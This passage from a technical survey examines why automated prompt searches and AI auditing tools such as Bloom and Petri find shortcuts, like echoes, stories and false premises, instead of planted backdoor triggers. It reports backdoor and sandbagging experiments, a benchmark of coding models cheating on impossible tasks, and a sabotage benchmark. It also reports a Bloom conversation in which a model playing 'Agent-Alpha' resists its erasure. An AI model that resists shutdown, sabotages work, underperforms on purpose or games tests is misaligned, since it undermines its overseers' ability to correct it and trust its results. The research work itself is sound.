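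Li and colleagues had already run into the problem in an experiment on requests that a model should refuse. The target was an opening that agrees to the request, but a model can agree and then write nothing harmful, so they added a judge to check the rest of the response. They note that the separate program they used for the final grading gives some false positives.

For future work, they suggest giving the judge tools or access to external databases. This should help when the judge doesn't know the facts, which may be the case with bulls and colours. It wouldn't help much with the vampire, where the problem is the rubric.

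Another limit of the score is that the input that really caused an output may not score best, as with the planted triggers in the 2023 contest. In a small test of the two-stage method, Li and colleagues took ordinary prompts, had the model respond, and generated rubrics from the responses. The original prompts scored −0.77 on average, while the investigator's prompts scored higher, at −0.70.

### A rule against direct orders

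Some newer tools let the auditor model hold a whole conversation. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe an open-source tool that starts from a written description of a behaviour and works in four stages:

1. A model analyses the description and any example conversations.
2. It invents scenarios in which the behaviour might occur.
3. An auditor model plays the user, and any software tools in the scenario, in a conversation with the target model.
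4. A judge rates the conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target model shows the behaviour.

The elicitation rate is the share of conversations with a rating of at least 7.

An auditor model could get a high rating by telling the target model what to do. To discourage this, BLOOM-WILT, a 2026 extension of Bloom, instructs its judge to give a lower rating if the auditor's messages directly tell the target model to show the behaviour. BLOOM-WILT uses Bloom's judging stage unchanged, so the same rule probably applies in Bloom.

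The following constructed examples use the travel assistant again. The behaviour is "The assistant claims that an open bridge is closed", and the assistant's reply supports that claim in each example.

| What the auditor model writes | Does the rule apply? | What the reply shows |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me that the bridge is closed." | Yes | The assistant follows orders. |
| "Continue my story: the guard lowered the barrier and turned to the cyclist." | Probably not | The assistant can write a plausible next line. |
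| "Since the bridge closed last night, which ferry should I take?" | Probably not | The assistant accepts a false premise. |
| "Can I cycle across the bridge today?" | No | The assistant makes the mistake by itself. |

The rule handles the direct order well, which is the closest equivalent of an echo. The story contains a request to continue but no order to make the claim, so a judge that applies the rule literally has no reason to lower the rating. The vampire prompt would pass for the same reason.

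In a published BLOOM-WILT conversation on self-preservation, the target model plays an intelligence agent called "Agent-Alpha" and learns that its operators will erase it and install a successor. It decides to save itself, and the conversation received the highest possible rating. Nobody ordered the model to resist, so the rule doesn't apply. But the case is still hard to judge, because many stories about artificial intelligence continue this way, and the conversation alone can't show whether the model would resist in a real deployment or was just playing the part.

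Leading premises are more difficult, because accepting one is sometimes the fault the auditor wants to find. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a newer implementation of Bloom, includes a ready-made behaviour in which the model agrees with users who are mildly wrong. Testing for that requires a user who is wrong, so a rule that penalised every false premise would make the test useless. In a test for false beliefs, however, the same premise would make the result hard to interpret.

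Even direct instructions are sometimes appropriate. One of Bloom's four published benchmarks measures sabotage over a long task, and the auditor model explicitly tells the target model to carry it out. Gupta and colleagues explain that they want to measure the model's ability to sabotage, not its own motivation. Applying the rule here would defeat the benchmark's purpose.

Lowering the rating also mixes two pieces of information. A rating of 5 could mean that the model showed the behaviour weakly, or that it did so strongly after being ordered to. If the judge recorded separately whether the conversation contained an order, a fictional frame or a false premise, the auditor could decide which cases to exclude. Bloom already lets the judge score additional qualities, so this would be a small change.

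Another option is to prevent the problem earlier by instructing the auditor model. Meridian Labs' example instruction is that the target model's system prompt, the text that sets up its role, should not make the behaviour more or less likely. This covers more than direct orders, but it applies only to the system prompt, and the vampire story could also come from the user.

### What the published checks measure

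The published checks of Bloom and Petri, a related tool for open-ended exploration, do not seem to measure how often findings are false because the auditor model asked for the behaviour or supplied it in a story.

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 conversations by hand for Bloom and compared their ratings with those of several judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human ratings, which is good agreement on how strongly the behaviour appears. But if the people and the judge both gave a high rating to a model that was playing a villain, the correlation would be high and the finding would still be misleading. The sample is also small. Even if all 40 conversations had been rated high and none had been a false finding, the true rate of false findings could be as high as 7%.

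In another check, Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give models ten unusual traits, such as flattery or growing enthusiasm, and compared them with the same models without these instructions. Bloom clearly distinguished the two versions for nine traits. For the tenth, self-promotion, the researchers read the conversations and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. They hid the instructions from the judge so that it couldn't use them to identify the altered models. The check therefore shows that Bloom detects instructed behaviour, but not whether the judge would discount an instruction it saw.

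The closest thing to a direct test comes from a benchmark that measures whether models favour themselves when judging options. Gupta and colleagues removed conversations that the judge had rated as unrealistic, as an invalid test, or as showing that the target model knew it was being evaluated. The elicitation rate rose slightly, but it should have fallen if invalid conversations had been inflating it. This is mildly reassuring for that benchmark, provided the judge counts tests with leading prompts as invalid.

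Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, show how much a rating from Petri can depend on the auditor model's instructions. They tested whether coding models cheat on impossible tasks, running 20 conversations for almost every combination of models and conditions. In one of four pairs of auditor and target models, the average rating on Petri's 10-point scale rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor model could read records of the target model's earlier behaviour on a similar benchmark. Across the four pairs, most of the increase also appeared when the auditor model received only the benchmark's abstract.

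Better information may have helped the auditor model build a more suitable test, which would make the higher ratings more accurate. It may also have led the auditor model to write scenarios that push harder towards cheating. These explanations can't be told apart from the average rating, so someone would have to read the conversations.

Slater and colleagues used three judge models, whose ratings agreed moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Averaging ratings from more judges can reduce random errors, but not a mistake they all make. If the description doesn't mention fiction, all three may accept the vampire story.

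### Looking for kinds of prompts

An auditor can also ask whether a finding holds for many similar prompts. Anthropic describes a method called abstractive red-teaming, which searches for categories of user queries instead of single prompts, because a real user is unlikely to send the exact wording of an optimised prompt. A category covers many queries that people might send.

For the matador prompt, a suitable category would be "questions about how bullfighters provoke the bull". If the model often gives the colour of the cape as the cause, the auditor has found a mistake that real users will encounter. The vampire prompt belongs to a category like "first-person accounts of a vampire bite", which would probably produce the false claim even more reliably. So a high rate of the false claim doesn't rule out a shortcut, but the category's name makes the shortcut in the vampire prompt easy to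 recognise.

Transluce, one of the organisations behind the rubric experiment, has since trained investigators to write realistic prompts, according to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. Transluce also calculates a lower bound on how often a model's responses meet a description. The bound is useful for rare behaviours, but it depends on the description just as Li and colleagues' success rate does.

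## Why the search reaches a shortcut first

The searches described so far used different models, targets and methods, but many of them returned a shortcut instead of the intended cause. There are four plausible explanations: the score depends only on the output, prompts with a shortcut may outnumber prompts with the trigger, a search can approach a shortcut one token at a time, and language models are good at copying and following instructions.

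These explanations are compatible, and more than one is probably true. The evidence is strongest for the explanations based on the score and the gradual approach. The argument from numbers is weaker than it first looks, and nobody seems to have directly tested how much the model's abilities matter.

### Seven cases compared

| Case | Target | Shortcut | Countermeasure | What the countermeasure leaves open |
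|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing GPT-2 (Jones and colleagues) | A toxic comment or a senator's name | Copies of the output, lists of names | A ban on shared tokens, lowercase prompts only | Synonyms, translations, words that the tokeniser cuts differently |
| Investigator models (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues) | A passage of web text | Repeating the passage | A penalty on prompts that earlier investigators would write | Paraphrases, and copies from the first investigator, which stays in the mixture |
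| Memorisation test (Schwarzschild and colleagues) | A passage from the training data | Repeating the passage | The prompt must be shorter than the output | Prompts that supply only the rare words |
| Stories (Graham and colleagues) | A single word | Inserting the word, or using its other meaning | A word filter, cross-entropy between 3 and 9 | "Shingles" and "however" |
| Sandbagging models (Graham and colleagues) | A wrong answer | Question switching, task switching | A probe that recognises the trigger | Where an auditor would get labelled examples |
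| Planted triggers (the 2023 contest; Li, Yang and colleagues) | A harmful string, or one answer from a fixed list | Other strings that work as well | CSO, tested only on the fixed list | Triggers that resemble the target answer, and free text |
| Described behaviours (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues; Gupta and colleagues) | A judge's verdict | Stories that contain the claim, false premises | A lower rating after direct orders | Fiction and false premises without an order |

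Most of these countermeasures restrict the prompt's text. They work against the shortcuts they target, but a different wording often gets around them. The probe and CSO instead use the model's internal activity, and they came closest to recovering planted triggers.

The investigators and the tools for described behaviours use language models to write prompts, and shortcuts still appear, so replacing tokens one at a time can't be the only cause.

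### The score depends only on the output

The search scores each prompt x by log p(y | x), so a trigger and an echo that make the target y equally probable get the same score. Improving the search can't change this. The trigger ranks first only if it makes the target more probable than every shortcut does.

Planted triggers often fail this test. In the 2023 contest, the winning team found that its search moved away from them to prompts that scored better.

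The plain score can even lead an auditor to suspect the wrong behaviour. Li, Yang and colleagues trained a film review model to answer "positive" after its trigger. The best single token for that answer scored 0.241 (lower is better), but "bland" scored 0.064 as a trigger for "negative".

They also considered excluding words that already suggest the target answer. But when this model was given only the trigger word "seriously", the probability of "positive" was at least 98%, and 520 other tokens made it even more probable. So a list long enough to exclude the ordinary words of praise might exclude the trigger too.

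In the same group's work on backdoors that lengthen summaries, a search that only maximised output length flagged 66 of 80 clean models as backdoored. With the CSO penalty, it flagged 13. Words like "extensively" produced long summaries from clean models too, so a long summary is poor evidence of a backdoor.

*Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar problem. Some planted sequences produce only a weak signal in the output probabilities, so they are hard to distinguish from harmless text to which the model assigns very high probability.

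However, a search that uses a score based on the output sometimes does find the trigger. When "seriously" was the whole trigger, the search that only maximised length recovered it in all 80 backdoored models. This search scores all 41,000 to 53,000 English tokens in the vocabulary, so it always tests a one-token trigger. Whether a search finds the trigger therefore depends on the trigger's length and how the search proposes candidates, as well as on the score.

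The problem also largely disappears when the auditor wants to know about the score itself. In some ContextBench tasks, the auditor wants to know which text activates a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many parts, each ideally tied to one concept. For about 95% of the roughly 100 features compared, EPO found text that activated the feature more strongly than the best examples from a large collection of ordinary text. One feature had a misleading published description, and EPO's prompts showed that it mostly responds to the number "1". A prompt full of ones would be a useless shortcut in many audits, but here it shows the auditor what activates the feature.

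### How many prompts contain the target?

Suppose a prompt has m tokens from a vocabulary of V, and we want to know how many prompts contain a particular string of k tokens. The string can start in m − k + 1 places, and each of the other m − k positions can hold any token. The number is therefore about:

(m − k + 1) · V^(m − k)

(This counts a prompt twice if it contains the string twice, but such prompts are rare enough to ignore.)

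With m = 20 and V = 256,000, about 19 · V¹⁸ prompts contain a given two-token target, and about 18 · V¹⁷ contain a given three-token trigger. There are therefore 19/18 · V, or about 270,000, prompts with the target for every prompt with the trigger.

This overstates the case because a model doesn't always copy a target in its prompt. With eighteen random tokens around the target, the model may well continue with something else. Even if the trigger always works, copying prompts are still more numerous as long as the model repeats the target in more than one in 270,000 of the prompts that contain it. Nobody seems to have measured how often models repeat a target surrounded by random tokens.

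The induction heads described earlier suggest it could be close to this limit. They copy the target when the prompt's last token matches the token just before the target. Each additional token that must be right divides the number of prompts that work by 256,000, as the third row of the table shows.

| What the 20-token prompt must contain | Number of prompts | Compared with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
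| A three-token trigger | 18 · V¹⁷ | – |
| A two-token target | 19 · V¹⁸ | 270,000 times as many |
| The same target, and a last token that matches the token before it | 17 · V¹⁷ | 0.94 times as many |
| The same target straight after a fixed three-token instruction | 16 · V¹⁵ | One for every 74 billion |

The advantage disappears if copying requires the matching token, and the trigger is far more common than the copy if copying requires a particular instruction. An instruction can be worded in many ways, but hardly in 74 billion ways of equal length. The argument also fails for long targets, such as the web passages that investigator models learned to copy, because each additional target token makes the copy rarer. So the figure of 270,000 holds only for short targets that the model copies very easily.

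The score can also guide a search to text that random sampling would almost never produce. EPO's prefixes contained the password "flower" about 1,600 times as often as random prefixes would, and EPO often inserted the target word into a story, although almost no random sentence would contain it.

The number of different strings that work probably matters more than the number of prompts that contain one particular string. In one of the models that lengthen summaries, Li, Yang and colleagues ranked about 41,000 single tokens by their effect. The 3,479th token, "table", still made the average summary about 200 tokens longer than the reference. Thousands of tokens unrelated to the planted trigger, "Tell me seriously", therefore had much of the effect the search was meant to find.

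*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that backdoored models also gave harmful responses after trigger words that nobody had planted, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Both findings mean that more prompts set off the backdoor, which should help a search for the behaviour alone. But the unplanted triggers make the planted wording harder to identify, because more of the working prompts don't contain it.

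Research on writing better task instructions also suggests this. *SAGE* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which randomly chosen examples improved a model's performance more than leading methods for rewriting instructions did. It concludes that there are many good local optima, which are prompts that work well and that no small change improves. These prompts were scored on task performance, so the finding may not apply to a search for one exact output.

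### One token at a time

A search that replaces one token at a time can only follow a path on which each replacement improves the score. Such a path often exists for an echo but may not exist for a password of several tokens.

Suppose someone has trained the travel assistant to answer "the bridge is closed" whenever the prompt contains "lovely blooming flower". The search starts from a six-token greeting, and each word or colon is one token. The log-probabilities in this table are invented.

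| Replacements | Towards an echo | log p(y \| x) | Towards the password | log p(y \| x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Good morning and welcome to you" | −14.0 | "Good morning and welcome to you" | −14.0 |
| 1 | "Good morning and bridge to you" | −11.5 | "Good morning and welcome to flower" | −14.0 |
| 2 | "Good morning and bridge to closed" | −9.0 | "Good morning and welcome blooming flower" | −14.0 |
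| 3 | "Good morning and bridge is closed" | −6.5 | "Good morning and lovely blooming flower" | −0.1 |
| 4 | "Good morning the bridge is closed" | −4.0 | | |
| 5 | "Good: the bridge is closed" | −3.0 | | |
| 6 | "Repeat: the bridge is closed" | −0.4 | | |

The password needs half as many replacements and ends with a better score. But after one replacement, the search keeps "bridge" because −11.5 is a better score than −14.0. Even with two-thirds of the password in place, the score is unchanged from the start, so the search has no basis for keeping "flower" or "blooming".

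The last step alone wouldn't be very hard. With "blooming flower" in place, there are 6 × 256,000 = 1,536,000 possible single replacements, and one of them completes the password. A full EPO run scores 76,800 prompts, so random replacements would find the right one in about 5% of runs. If the gradient ranked "lovely" among the 512 best candidates for its position, the search would have only 6 × 512 = 3,072 replacements to try. At 256 per round, this would take about twelve rounds.

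That depends on the gradient being informative. *ADAPT* (2026) describes GCG as assuming that a token's gradient predicts how inserting the token will change the score. If "flower" has no effect without the other two words, the gradient may not lead the search to try it. This fits the ContextBench results for longer passwords, where none of the sampled prefixes contained any of the right words.

Researchers who study search problems call such a flat region neutral. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025), a paper on automatic software testing, distinguishes neutrality from ruggedness. In a neutral region, the score stays the same when the search moves to a new candidate. A rugged landscape has many local optima, and similar candidates can have very different scores.

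Searches for prompts seem to face both problems. The password is an example of neutrality. The 60 EPO runs on one neuron are evidence of ruggedness, because they ended in very different places. Among reasonably readable prompts (cross-entropy below 5), the highest activation ranged from 0 to 8.6 across runs. Thompson and colleagues also found that this neuron responds to "i.e." and to "for example", and more strongly to "i.e. for example". In this case each phrase raises the activation by itself, so a search can add them one at a time.

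Some triggers can also work when only part of the trigger is present. *ContextBench*'s headline model sometimes responded to a single word like "Ukraine". *BadEngram* (2026) plants backdoors in a memory component that responds to token sequences. Its full trigger worked on 96.60% of inputs, and the first five tokens alone worked on 79.75%.

But the same tokens worked only 0.12% of the time in reverse order and 0.08% in a shuffled order, so a search could find every token of this trigger and still get almost no credit. A random start is also far from having five correct tokens in the right order, so the result suggests partial credit near the end of a search but not at the beginning. Backdoors in ordinary model weights may behave differently.

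Rare tokens may also mislead the search. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models learn less about tokens that seldom appear in the training text, and that these tokens may therefore give a stronger signal during a search. They haven't tested this, but it might help explain why some results contain odd fragments unrelated to either the target or a trigger.

If single-token replacements are the obstacle, larger changes should help. Graham and colleagues built EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting to make such changes. EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate a feature most, plus some random others, and has a second language model fill in the rest. On sparse autoencoder features, EPO-Inpainting beat ordinary EPO in 60% of cases (95% confidence interval 50.5% to 69.6%). EPO-Assist did so in 57%, with a confidence interval that includes 50%.

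These gains are modest, and the published figures for trigger recovery cover only EPO and GCG. Even larger changes would probably not be enough to find a password. GPT-4o can turn fragments into a sentence, but if none of them relates to the password, it should be no more likely than EPO to write "lovely blooming flower".

### Copying and following instructions

A shortcut only works if the model does what the prompt asks. Capable models generally do, even when the request is badly written. Graham and colleagues give an example of task switching, "name an alphabet and all the letters", and one of question switching, "atherosclerosis and diabetes and cancer all", followed by a blank. Both prompts are incomplete or odd, but they still diverted the model from the science question.

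Shortcuts could be easier to reach when a model responds to partial instructions, because even half an instruction would improve the score and the search could build on it. A weaker model might ignore the fragment, which would leave the search with no change in score to guide it, as with the password.

Copying doesn't require a model that follows instructions. GPT-2, Pythia-12B and the Llama model the investigators studied only continue text, and copying appeared in searches on all three. Echoes and task switching depend more on instruction training, but none of the seven cases seems to include a comparison of how often they occur in weaker and stronger models.

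Reliability alone wouldn't favour a shortcut such as an echo over a planted trigger, because planted triggers often work almost every time too. Which one the search reaches first depends on whether the model also responds to imperfect versions of each.

One of the published prompts doesn't fit this explanation. The prefix "Japanese women embody and project strength and..." caused sandbagging, although it contains no instruction and has no obvious connection with the password or the question. Graham and colleagues found many such inputs and call them inexplicable.

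Researchers could test the role of ability by running the same search on a model that only continues text and on its instruction-trained version, then counting each kind of shortcut. If instruction training matters, echoes and task switching should be more common in the instruction-trained version, while plain copying should change less.

### What the exceptions suggest

When Graham and colleagues replaced the difference between two answers with a probe for the auditing trigger, EPO came much closer to the trigger. The vocabulary size and the model's ability to follow instructions stayed the same, so these two factors can't explain the earlier failure by themselves.

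The probe probably gave no credit for switched questions and some credit for partial progress. Reducing its output to yes or no could separate these effects, because the search would still get no credit for a switched question but would no longer get any for partial progress. If the search then failed, partial credit would be the more important factor.

CSO gives a cleaner test of the score's effect, because the search adds tokens in the same way with and without the penalty. Li, Yang and colleagues counted how many tokens of the trigger "Briefly summarize" the search recovered in ten models of each of four types. For each type, it recovered between 14 and 19 of the 20 trigger tokens with the penalty and none without it, a difference due to the score alone.

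The penalty may not help with every backdoor. In the film review model, the true trigger mostly moved the internal activity slightly away from that of genuinely positive reviews. But *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* studied triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests, and found that they make its internal activity resemble its activity on harmless requests. If an auditor used harmless requests as the ordinary examples, the penalty could count against the trigger.

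The stories are an exception of a different kind, because many edits used none of the shortcuts that Graham and colleagues looked for. At least 10 of 20 edits by EPO, 10 of 20 by GCG and 18 of 20 by EPO-Assist used none. These counts are minimums because an edit could show more than one shortcut. Some of these edits may still be gibberish or use a shortcut that the researchers didn't look for, but the search doesn't always end in copying, even when copying takes only one replacement.

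A likely reason is that the search can build up the intended cause here one word at a time. If the target is "dead", then "drought", "neglected" and "weeds" can each make it more likely, whereas a password has no related words that do this.

GPT-4o's edits suggest that the score isn't the main problem in the stories. GPT-4o had the target word but wrote its edits without using the score, and Graham and colleagues mention only one case where it inserted the word. In the revised results, its best edit still beat EPO's in 87.5% of the stories. Part of this advantage comes from having about seven times as many eligible edits to choose from, but its average improvement was also at least as good (2.41 against 1.80, with overlapping confidence intervals).

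So edits that give a proper reason can score as well as the shortcuts. EPO often missed them, probably because it can insert "rash" with a single replacement, while a sentence about a politician who wrote his plan overnight needs several words that fit together.
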